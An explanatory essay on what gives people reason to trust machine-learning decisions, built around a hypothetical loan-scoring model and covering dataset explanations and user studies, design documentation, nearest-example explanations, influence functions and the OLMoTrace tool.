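# Training data, model internals and tested results as grounds for trusting machine-learning decisions

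## What a machine-learning system can show the people it decides about

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks use it to score loan applications, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, and employers to sort job candidates. The people these systems decide about can rarely see how a decision was made, and researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about what would give those people good reason to trust it. Three possible answers are a description of the examples the system learned from, an account of how the system works, and evidence of how well its decisions have turned out.

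Suppose a lender holds records of 20,000 past loans. Each record contains what the lender knew when it granted the loan, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower later defaulted. About 2,000 borrowers did. The lender uses these records to build a system that estimates each new applicant's chance of default. The estimates average 10%. One applicant's estimate is 60%, and the lender refuses her the loan.

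If a score of 60% is a sound estimate of the risk of default, about sixty of every hundred loan applicants with that score would default and forty would repay. An applicant cannot tell from the score which group she is in. The system can therefore work exactly as its builders intended and still reject someone who would have repaid in full.

The lender could show her three things. The first is the training data, meaning the examples from which the system learned. Here that would be the 20,000 loans, or more likely a description of them, since the files concern other people. The second is the model, the trained mathematical function that calculated the 60% from her application. The third is the record of past decisions and how the loans turned out. The lender could disclose any one of these and withhold the other two, and it could also be less than truthful. *The explanation dialogues* (2025),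 a study of what legal experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, used a very similar loan scenario, with refusal at a risk score of 0.5, and assumed that the bank explains itself honestly, which a real applicant cannot be sure of.

### From past loans to a score

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a training algorithm takes many inputs paired with known outputs and returns a model that predicts the output for a new input. A separate decision rule then turns the prediction into an action.

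For the lender, the simplest version starts from a weighted sum:

z = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × missed payments

A second formula, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total, z, into a risk between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are poor. The algorithm compares the predicted risk for each past loan with what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), adds up the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the sum smaller. It repeats this until the sum stops shrinking. The average risk of 10% corresponds to a total of −2.2 and the applicant's risk of 60% to a total of 0.4, so the applicant's figures have added about 2.6 to the total compared with somebody at the average risk. The lender sets the cut-off for refusal, and moving it would change who gets a loan without changing the model.

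This procedure searches the records for whatever goes together with default, not for reasons. Lipton gives the example of a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them may learn to call every orange thing a basketball, and it will still score well on other pictures from the same set.

A weighted sum of ten inputs has eleven adjustable numbers, or parameters, and a patient reader can go through them. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses this type of model, called logistic regression, and cites interpretability as a reason. Other lenders use larger models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank in India whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees. The bank must still tell a refused applicant its main reasons in writing. Each tree is a series of a few yes-or-no questions (are the debts more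 than half the income? has there been a missed payment this year?), and the answers lead to a small number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees. A single tree is easy to follow, but the sum is harder because the same debt counts differently from tree to tree, depending on the answers to the other questions.

Neural networks are even harder to explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that they can have more parameters than there are data points to learn from, and that these parameters interact in ways that make it impossible to trace an output conclusively to combinations of inputs. The paper also cites research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. By that measure, an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow all the way from input to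 output, has to be very small. Lipton adds that size can matter more than type, because a weighted sum with very many inputs, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### What an outsider gets to see

A local explanation of a machine-learning decision covers that decision alone. It might tell a refused applicant that her debts raised her score more than anything else did. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. Neither explanation can be inferred from the other, since debt could be the most influential factor overall and play hardly any part in a particular refusal. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, makes the same distinction with a plant-identification app. The global explanation is that the app uses colour and leaf shape, and a local explanation is that a particular leaf lacks the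 five points of a maple.

A system's output is its decision or score, here the 60% and the refusal, while the outcome is what later happens in the world, such as a borrower repaying. (Usage varies. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, calls an explanation "outcome-based" when it concerns one particular decision, whatever happens later.) The refused applicant has no outcome, because the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the people it accepted, so they don't show the mistake she has most reason to fear, which is being refused a loan she would have repaid.

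How much an outsider can check depends on their access. With black-box access, a tester can submit invented applications and see the resulting scores. White-box access adds the model internals, meaning the parameters and intermediate computations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to being able to inspect every component as well. Neither includes the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes data, documentation and deployment details separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Somebody could therefore have every parameter of the lender's model without having seen any of the 20,000 loans. They also couldn't learn whether borrowers repaid by querying the model, because the repayments are recorded in the lender's accounts.

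### Trust, reliance and warrant

People mean several things by trust in a model. One is confidence that it performs well, and Lipton points out that if this were the only meaning, a sufficiently accurate model would need no explaining. People may also mean that the model will serve the real purpose and not only the narrower target it was trained on. Or they may mean that they are comfortable handing over control, and for that it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

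Experimenters have found it useful to distinguish trust from reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the act of adopting the advice. A loan officer may have little trust in a system's score but follow it because the bank insists. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this reliance appropriate, because the officer has not distinguished good advice from bad.

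Information about risks can change how much people trust a system without helping them decide when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of 500 participants structured information about the risks of asking chatbots for health advice, while the rest saw only a generic disclaimer. The information lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not measure the quality of anyone's choices.

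Researchers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for a machine. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), there is broad agreement that people rely on artefacts, but not that they can trust them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) keeps the word, arguing that people attribute intentions to AI systems. Under its definition, a person trusts a system when she believes it will keep to a particular "contract" and accepts being vulnerable if it does not, so trust requires risk. The contract might be that the scores are accurate, or that the lender does not discriminate by race.

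On this account, trust is *warranted* when the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. One can test this by changing how good the system is and seeing whether the trust changes too. If the applicant trusts the lender because its website looks expensive, she would trust it just as much with a broken model behind the same website, so her trust is unwarranted even if the original model is excellent.

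### Two grounds for trust, and where the training data belongs

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust, using doctors as an example. *Intrinsic* trust rests on a reasoning process one can follow, as when a doctor cites respectable studies for her diagnosis. *Extrinsic* trust rests on evaluation, as with a doctor who has a long history of getting diagnoses right.

For intrinsic trust, the applicant has to understand how the model reached 60%, and that reasoning has to match her own idea of good reasoning about loans. If she has no such idea, even a readable model will not help her. An explanation also will not help if she does not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on predicting which students would drop out, in which one of the AI system's explanations contained a hidden instruction.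 Of the participants who were shown the instruction, 87% failed to follow it. The AI suggestion in that task agreed with what they had already chosen, so they had little reason to read closely, and the researchers judged the instruction too well hidden. Still, we cannot assume that people take in an explanation just because it is displayed.

Extrinsic trust depends on the evaluation. It can come from an expert's word, from results after the system went into use, or from a test set (cases with known answers). Whatever the source, the applicant needs some assurance that the cases examined resemble the ones to come, and that the measure captures the contract she cares about. For example, a low default rate shows that the lender makes few bad loans, but it gives her almost no information about how many good borrowers the lender turns away.

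Training data doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because a description of the 20,000 loans neither explains how the model arrived at 60% nor tests the model. Jacovi and colleagues match dataset documents to requirements such as privacy and data quality, and suggest that documentation might support intrinsic trust, but they do not give the data its own category.

Under their test of warrant, an honest description of the training data can warrant trust with respect to faults that begin in the data, but it does little for faults that enter later. Suppose the lender publishes such a description of the loans, and the applicant comes to trust the scores because of it. An engineer then ruins the model with a bad choice of settings. The description stays the same and so does her trust, which therefore gives her no protection against that kind of failure. Cen and Alur explain that the same training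 data can produce many different models, depending on the type of model, the settings and the learning algorithm, and that these may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Now suppose instead that the fault lies in the data, because the applicant is self-employed and only 50 of the 20,000 borrowers were. An honest description would include that fact, and she could adjust her trust accordingly.

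Some contracts are only about the data. If an applicant wants to know that the lender's system did not learn from people's social-media contacts, which researchers have tried as a basis for credit scoring, an account of the data can reassure her in a way that good results cannot. The data also affects how much to trust the other kinds of evidence. An excellent overall record gives a self-employed applicant little reason to trust the system if its data includes hardly anyone like her.

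### Who is asking

The person decided about, the professional using the system, the organisation buying it and the regulator run different risks. In Jacovi and colleagues' credit example, the loan officer risks a default, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. The applicant needs reasons she can check, contest or act on, and the officer needs to know when to overrule the score. A bank buying a model needs to know how it will perform on the bank's own customers, often without seeing inside it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators want to assess the whole model, with documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such formality may conflict with the simplicity that ordinary users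 look for. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds the applicant's lawyer, who may be unable to make sense of raw audit data. The roles are not fixed, and *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own, as a loan officer must when a customer asks her to explain a refusal.

An applicant may need more than a correct technical explanation. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the applicant is also owed a legal justification. If a lender tells a 55-year-old man that his age contributed 40% towards his rejection, he learns how the score arose but not whether the lender was entitled to count his age against him.

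Most authors combine these routes. The ICO lists six types of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it, and the system's safety and performance, and leaves organisations to combine them to suit the decision and the audience. Authors disagree about which route should matter most. Advocates of dataset explanations, which describe the training data to users, start from what the system learned, whereas Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, argued in 2017 for looking at a system's outputs. Among auditors, Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the model actually in use, though they accept that it cannot reveal what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues hold that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit, since there are too many possible inputs to test and a system can pass simple discrimination tests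 even when its reasoning is biased. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that nobody can fully explain, provided that the models perform better and the banks add safeguards. Górski would not accept good performance as a substitute for reasons that a refused applicant can check against the law.

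## The case for describing the training data

A machine-learning algorithm looks for patterns in its examples, so faults in the examples tend to reappear in its decisions. Advocates of dataset explanations start from this problem. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) describes a language tool that learned to associate doctors with men and nurses with women because it was trained on Google News articles with a gender bias. Groups that the data hardly covers can also fare badly. Developers know this and often go back to the dataset when a system goes wrong, but users rarely learn anything about the data. The practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* also confirmed that data quality often matters most for performance. The end users in that study were open to explanations based on training data, though they did not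 necessarily put them first.

Anyone can describe a dataset in ordinary words, and a refused loan applicant doesn't need algebra to understand that the lender's records include hardly any self-employed people. The same description also applies whatever type of model the lender uses. If the lender replaces its weighted sum with a neural network, it has to rewrite any explanation of how the model works, but its description of the 20,000 loans remains correct.

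### From datasheets to explanations for users

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each one with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should have one too. Their main concern was that a model is unlikely to work well if it is used in conditions that differ from those in its training data, or if the data reflects unwanted social biases.

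A dataset's creators fill in a datasheet by answering a list of questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) gives examples. Under "motivation", the creators state why they made the dataset and on whose behalf. Under "composition", they describe what each item represents and whether the data identifies subgroups, for instance by gender or race. Under "collection process", they explain how they acquired the data, who did the work and whether the people concerned knew about it. Other sections cover preprocessing and labelling, suitable and unsuitable uses, distribution and maintenance.

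Preprocessing matters because its effects may not be visible in the data. If some loan files had no income figure, the lender might have filled the gaps with the most common income, and anyone reading the records later would take those figures for real ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording such choices in the datasheet, and requiring a datasheet before an organisation can register a training dataset.

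Datasheets are for developers. Anik (2020), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, the master's thesis behind the 2021 paper, describes how he adapted them for users. He picked out the questions that seemed relevant to a non-specialist, tried presenting the answers as flowcharts and summaries, and settled on questions and answers under five headings. For the lender, a short version might look like this (the details are invented):

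| Category | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | How many loans does the data cover? | 20,000 personal loans, of which about 2,000 ended in default |
| Collection | How did we label them? | "Default" if the borrower missed three payments in a row, otherwise "repaid" |
| Demographics | What work did the borrowers do? | 17,950 employees, 2,000 pensioners, 50 self-employed |
| Recommended usage | What is the data suitable for? | Estimating risk on personal loans, but not on mortgages or business loans |
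| Potential issues | Who is missing? | Everyone we refused, because we don't know whether they would have repaid |
| Potential issues | Are there known errors? | In a check of 400 files, 12 had the wrong income |
| General information | How old is the data? | We granted the loans between 2018 and 2022 and have not updated the data since |

A self-employed applicant can learn from this table that the lender has very little evidence about people like her. If the 50 self-employed borrowers defaulted at the average rate, five of them defaulted. With so few cases, the true rate for self-employed people could plausibly be anything from about 3% to 22%, whereas the rate for borrowers as a whole is between 9.6% and 10.4%. But she cannot learn why her own score was 60%, since an applicant with a score of 2% would receive the same table.

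A reader can also miss a flaw that the description reveals. Anik includes a complete explanation for an imaginary system that advises judges on bail, based on real records of 11,757 defendants in Florida. One of its 25 answers shows that the label for each defendant was a risk score from 1 to 10, rather than whether the person later committed another offence. A system trained on those labels would learn to imitate the earlier scores, including their mistakes. The section on potential issues does not mention this problem.

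### How people reacted

Anik and Bunt first interviewed 17 people, whom they found through campus posters and personal contacts. Twelve considered themselves technical, and two were machine-learning experts. Nine did not know that machine-learning systems could have fairness problems, and one reasoned that computers are accurate and so must be fair. After seeing an early version of the explanations, all 17 liked the idea and 16 thought it could affect their trust. Fourteen thought the explanations contained enough information, while three found them shallow. The experts were more doubtful, and one worried that the public would not understand the entry on preprocessing and that a list of known issues would prompt complaints whether or not the system was fair.

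The participants also rated each item for clarity and usefulness. In response, Anik and Bunt expanded almost all the answers and dropped the questions about who created the dataset, who funded it and how it is maintained, because people had understood them but not found them useful. Dropping the first two is debatable. A journalist might look for the funder's name first, even though someone who has never considered what a funder might want from a dataset will see little use in it.

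Twenty-seven people completed the second study. Nine were "experts", which could mean having taken a single machine-learning course, eight were "intermediates" from computing or engineering, and ten were beginners. Each read about four systems in random order, each with a dataset explanation. The explanations for the bail system and a system that recognises facial expressions showed obvious flaws in the data, such as small samples, lopsided demographics and known errors. The data for a university admissions system and a system that identifies speakers by voice looked fairly balanced. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each scenario and gave an interview at the end.

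| Median rating | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation gave ideas about the data | 1–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The trust score is the sum of answers on seven-point scales, and the gap of 4.5 is three quarters of a point per answer. Even with flawed data, median trust was above the scale's midpoint of 24. Expertise made no significant difference to any measure. Median trust was 28.0 among beginners, 26.75 among intermediates and 31.5 among experts, but with eight to ten people per group, only a large difference would have been detectable. Anik and Bunt accept that a bigger sample might show a difference.

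In the interviews, all 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust. For 22 of them, the effect depended on what the explanations said. The other five trusted the systems more just because an explanation existed, which they took as a sign of openness. Eighteen named demographics as the most influential part. One expert imagined being a rejected applicant from India and finding that only 1% of the data came from Indians. Twenty-one felt that the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent, but six did not think them sufficient, including three experts who wanted to know which factors had driven the decisions. Four experts expected people without their training to struggle, a concern that no beginner or intermediate raised.

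People can find an explanation easy to understand and still misread it. One expert had less confidence in the bail system because of its "pretty high error rate". The explanation gave a rate of 3.75%, but this was the share of sampled cases in which a wrong name or birth date had led to a mismatch between a person and a criminal record. The explanation did not include the error rate of the system's predictions. The size of a training set can also mislead people. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, took a large training set as a sign of accuracy. The lender's set of 20,000 loans is large, but a set ten times larger would still contain nobody the lender had refused.

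### Trust in the description and trust in the system

The second study had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show whether dataset explanations raise or lower trust overall. Anik and Bunt cite earlier evidence that people respond well to explanations, and they preferred to cover more scenarios. The interview evidence is mixed, since a few participants thought they would have trusted the systems more if they had not seen the data.

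Another weakness is that the bail and facial-expression systems always came with flawed data, and the other two always with balanced data. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect what people think of algorithms in bail hearings. Giving half the participants a bail system with balanced data would have separated the two effects. The interviews indicate that the data probably mattered, but not how much.

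The participants also never used a working system. Anik and Bunt adapted real datasets, adding flaws and inventing some details, and asked participants to imagine the rest. Participants played the judge in the bail scenario and the administrator in the admissions scenario, so the results apply more directly to a loan officer than to someone refused a loan. In *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, a summary on his website, Anik concludes that the explanations produced "calibrated, not inflated, trust". Calibrated trust matches a system's reliability, but nobody measured the reliability of any system. The study also could not show that the trust was warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because Anik and Bunt varied only the description of the system, not its quality. Participants drew sensible conclusions from what they read, but the facial-expression system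 might still have been the most accurate of the four.

*Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), a position paper on what to study next, calls for objective measures and tests on real systems. Such tests would need well-documented datasets and developers willing to describe them. One participant in *EUCA* thought companies might refuse, citing ownership or privacy, although some laws now require some disclosure.

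Later experiments by the same group suggest that presentation also matters. In 2024, Anik and Bunt described the data behind an automated hiring system to 39 people, either as a narrative or as questions and answers. The format affected what people criticised and how accurately. According to Anik's summary of the experiment, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, those with the question-and-answer version made more precise criticisms but missed problems they had not thought to ask about. The five-category explanation uses that format, so a self-employed applicant who never opens the demographics section would not learn that it concerns her.

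*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports the group's latest experiment, which compared short and detailed explanations with 32 participants. The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but participants preferred them and rated the system as fairer and more trustworthy. They also rated their own understanding as better. Some participants could open up the information step by step (progressive disclosure), which gave them a stronger sense of learning but did not reliably reduce the effort.

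The abstract presents these results as a reason to embrace detail, but they are also a concern. Both versions had the same core content, so people's trust rose because they read more about the data, not because the data was any better. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) warns that readers may come to feel that they understand a system better than they do, and notes that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. The researchers had asked people to list the system's strengths and weaknesses as a more objective check on understanding, but found the answers hard to mark, because readers could draw different but equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. One of their suggestions is a label warning users that the description can help them judge what the data covers, but not whether a particular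 prediction is correct or fair.

### From the data to the decisions

The warning is justified even when the description is complete and honest. A second hypothetical lender has 20,000 past loans, half to people on steady wages and half to seasonal workers. In both groups one borrower in ten defaulted, and all the labels are correct. The demographics section of its dataset explanation would look excellent. The model's only input is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year.

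| | Steady wages | Seasonal work | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 1,000, of whom 600 defaulted | 3,000, of whom 600 defaulted | 4,000, of whom 1,200 defaulted (30%) |
| Missed none | 9,000, of whom 400 defaulted | 7,000, of whom 400 defaulted | 16,000, of whom 800 defaulted (5%) |

The model has no data on which group an applicant belongs to, so it learns from the last column. It predicts a 30% risk for everyone who has missed a payment and 5% for everyone else. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Of the 9,000 people in each group who would repay, the lender turns away 400 of those on steady wages (about 4%) and 2,400 of the seasonal workers (about 27%). But the real risk for a seasonal worker who has missed a payment is 20%, which is below the cut-off. Missed payments are a much weaker sign of default for people with irregular incomes, and headcounts do not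 show this.

The table is itself a description of the data, so an advocate of dataset explanations could fairly argue that the lender should publish it. But a dataset with dozens of inputs and groups would yield thousands of such tables. The most practical way to find the important ones is to look at which applicants the model wrongly refuses, and a lender who does that is already testing the model's results.

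Removing the borrowers' occupation from the data would not help either, because the model never used it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes direct bias, where a model uses a protected characteristic such as gender, from indirect bias, where it uses a proxy correlated with that characteristic. In its experiment, people's trust in an indirectly biased model often changed when they received an explanation of the decisions along with information about the bias and the correlation behind it. A dataset explanation could report such correlations, but the five categories do not require it.

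Unbalanced data can still produce an accurate model. The first lender's data includes only 50 self-employed borrowers. If income, debts and missed payments affect repayment in the same way for them as for everybody else, the weights that the model learned from the other 19,950 will work for them too. The description of the data gives the lender a good reason to check how accurate the model is for self-employed borrowers, but it does not prove that the model is inaccurate for them.

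Balancing a dataset can even make a model worse. Suppose the first lender balances its records by keeping all 2,000 defaults but only 2,000 of the 18,000 repaid loans. Default would then look five times as common as it is, which in a weighted-sum model would add about 2.2 to every applicant's total unless the lender corrected for it. Someone with a true risk of 10% would get a score of 50%, and the applicant who scored 60% would get 93%.

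The data should usually resemble the cases the system will assess, the criterion Gebru and colleagues use. The bail data is 79% male, which is the right proportion if about four in five of the defendants who come before the judges are men, although one of Anik and Bunt's experts wanted equal numbers of men and women. The data may still include too few women for reliable estimates, but that depends on their number, not their share. To judge whether the proportion is right, a reader would need the make-up of both the data and the people the system will assess, and Anik's bail explanation gives only that of the data.

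A description of the training data is better at raising specific doubts about a model than at removing them. It can reveal that a lender has almost no evidence about self-employed people, but not that the lender's model treats seasonal workers well. The data can be an even weaker guide to how a language model will behave, because language models can pick up traits from training text that looks harmless.

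### Recording the choices

Much of the gap comes from decisions developers make after they have the data. At the second lender, somebody chose to use a single input and set the cut-off at 25%. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a law review article, argues that developers should document such decisions.

Selbst and Barocas base their argument on a distinction between two obstacles to judging a model. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and *nonintuitive* if people can understand the rules but have no sense of why they should hold. Suppose a lender's model assigns a higher risk to anyone who applies after midnight. An applicant can follow the arithmetic and still have no idea whether the rule is reasonable. Selbst and Barocas observe that people usually rely on intuition to judge whether what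 a model does is justified. Intuition works for rules that are obviously good or bad, but much of the value of machine learning lies in finding real patterns that nobody would have thought of, and those patterns seem strange to most people.

For such cases, Selbst and Barocas would look at how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender might record why it counts three missed payments as a default, how much accuracy the model lost when the lender tried leaving out the time of application, and whether it considered separate estimates for seasonal workers. The record would also cover the type of model and its settings, which a description of the data omits. It would probably be more useful to a regulator or a court than to an applicant, since regulators and courts can demand the documents and have time to read them.

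Documentation of this kind is evidence that developers took care, but careful developers sometimes build bad models. Selbst and Barocas claim only that documentation can sometimes justify a model when intuition cannot. A lender that writes its own record also has a motive to leave out embarrassing details.

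## Tracing one decision back to training examples

A dataset explanation is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't show which of the 20,000 past loans most affected the decision to refuse the woman with a score of 60%. Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples that most affected a particular output. Feature attribution, which belongs with explanations of the model, instead divides responsibility among inputs such as her income and debts. The lender could look for past loans that resemble her application, or estimate how her score would have changed if a particular loan had been missing from the data. Developers of language models can also search the training text for the wording of an answer.

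### Similar past cases

People often justify a decision by pointing to a similar case. According to *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020), Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 that models that do not themselves work by comparing cases should also be explained this way, and thought the approach would suit medicine, where training and practice revolve around cases.

A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts only from the outcomes of the k training examples most similar to the new case. If k is 5 and three of the five borrowers most like the applicant defaulted, it scores her risk of default at 60%, and those five loans fully explain the score. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) extends this approach to neural networks. The network learns how to represent each case, and a simpler model, such as a vote among the nearest training examples, makes the final decision.

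Even then, the lender has to show all five loans. If it shows only the nearest two, both borrowers may have repaid, and the refusal will look like a mistake. *Wrapper Boxes* suggests that in such cases it may be more intuitive to show the nearest examples whose majority agrees with the decision. That would make the explanation consistent but hide the two borrowers who repaid, whom the applicant would most like to know about. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that mixed outcomes among the neighbours are a sign that the prediction is uncertain.

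If the lender uses a weighted sum or a neural network, similar loans shown afterwards only illustrate the decision, because the model did not look them up to make it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes checking such illustrations by testing whether new cases with the same nearest example also get the same decision from the model. An applicant cannot run this check, and without the records she cannot even confirm that the loan she was shown is the nearest one.

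Which past borrower is most similar to an applicant also depends on how the lender measures similarity. Suppose the applicant earns $30,000 a year and has missed two payments. One past borrower earned $30,500 and missed none, another earned $32,000 and missed two, and all three had the same debts. If the lender calculates straight-line distance with income in dollars, the first borrower is much closer (about 500 against 2,000). With income in thousands of dollars, the second is slightly closer (2.00 against 2.06), so the applicant would see a different borrower just because the unit changed.

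### Removing one example

A past loan can resemble the application without having affected the score. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if a particular training example had been left out. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions, but doing this for every loan would take 20,000 rounds of training. Influence functions, a technique Koh and Liang took from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

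Suppose the training data consists of the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, and the model predicts their average, 5, for every new case. Without the 10, the average would be 3.75, a change of −1.25. The influence estimate is −1.0, and it comes from this formula:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(a)

| Symbol | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters after training | The prediction, 5 |
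| n | The number of training examples | 5 |
| a | The example to remove | The 10 |
| L(a) | The loss, a measure of the model's error on a | ½ × (5 − 10)² = 12.5 |
| ∇L(a) | The gradient, or how fast that loss changes as θ increases | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| H | The Hessian, or how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as θ increases | 1 |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H (for a single number, 1 divided by it) | 1 |

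The estimate is therefore 1/5 × 1 × (−5) = −1.0.

We can explain why the formula works by treating each number as pulling the prediction towards itself. At 5, the pulls cancel out because the 2 and the two 4s pull down by 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the 10 pulls up by 5, and the 5 does not pull. Removing the 10 leaves a downward pull of 5, or 1 when averaged over the five original examples, and the prediction has to fall until the pulls balance again. H is the rate at which the average pull weakens as the prediction moves. Here it is 1 per unit, so the estimated fall is 1. This estimate is too small because the formula still uses the H of all five examples. With only four left, the pull weakens by 0.8 per unit, so the actual fall is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 20,000 numbers it would be one part in 20,000.

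The example also shows how influence differs from similarity. Removing the 5 changes nothing, even though it matches the prediction exactly, while the 10 has the most influence despite being the furthest away. Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Some training images of a seven made the model less confident that another seven was a seven, which a search for similar images would not reveal.

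A second formula converts the change in the parameters into a change in the error on a new case, q:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(a)

The raised T means that we multiply the matching entries of two lists and add the results. A positive result means that removing the example would increase the error on q. A refused applicant's outcome is unknown, so the model's error on her application can't be calculated, but the lender can replace L(q) with her score and estimate how much each past loan raised or lowered it.

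Removing one training example usually hardly changes a prediction. The effect is largest where there are few similar examples. If the lender's model simply predicted the average default rate, removing one default would lower the prediction from 10% to 9.9955%. If the lender instead estimated a separate rate for its 50 self-employed borrowers, removing one of their five defaults would lower that rate from 10% to 8.2%.

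### Why the Hessian needs approximating

With one parameter, H is one number. A weighted sum with eleven parameters has an H with eleven rows and columns, because a change in any parameter can alter the gradient for every other. A network with a million parameters would need a table of a trillion entries, and inverting it would take around 10¹⁸ operations. Instead of writing out the table, Koh and Liang calculate its product with one gradient at a time, which takes about as much computation as the gradient itself, and approximate the inverse through repeated corrections. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the table with one built from much smaller tables.

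The formula also assumes that the average loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. This holds for logistic regression, the lender's weighted sum, if training includes a common penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression model of handwritten digits. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant to each entry on the diagonal of H, which also keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.

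Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that, for neural networks, influence estimates often agree poorly with the results of retraining without an example. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining from a new random start can lead to a different low point, damping changes the result, and a network that had not finished training will change with further training whether or not an example is missing. The estimates did agree well with the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they are now. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But a lender using a neural network could not rely on these estimates to tell an applicant "without this loan, your score would have been 58%".

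Retraining is an awkward standard for measuring an example's effect. Networks start from random parameters and see the examples in random order, so two training runs on identical data can give different outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that in a small network, this randomness obscured the effect of removing one example, which became visible only in averages over many runs. To measure the effects of removing each of 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on all the data and 50 models each with a different example missing, and did this 50 times, for a total of 2,550 runs.

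### Searching for the same words

In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, presented OLMoTrace, a tool that shows users where the wording of a chatbot's answer appears in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it works for the institute's own OLMo models. The training data of one of them comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tool processes each answer in five steps:

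1. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run on into the next sentence, and the tool drops any stretch that is part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every twenty tokens in the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the stretches with the smallest products.
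3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the user's question and the whole answer, and uses brighter colours for the more relevant ones.

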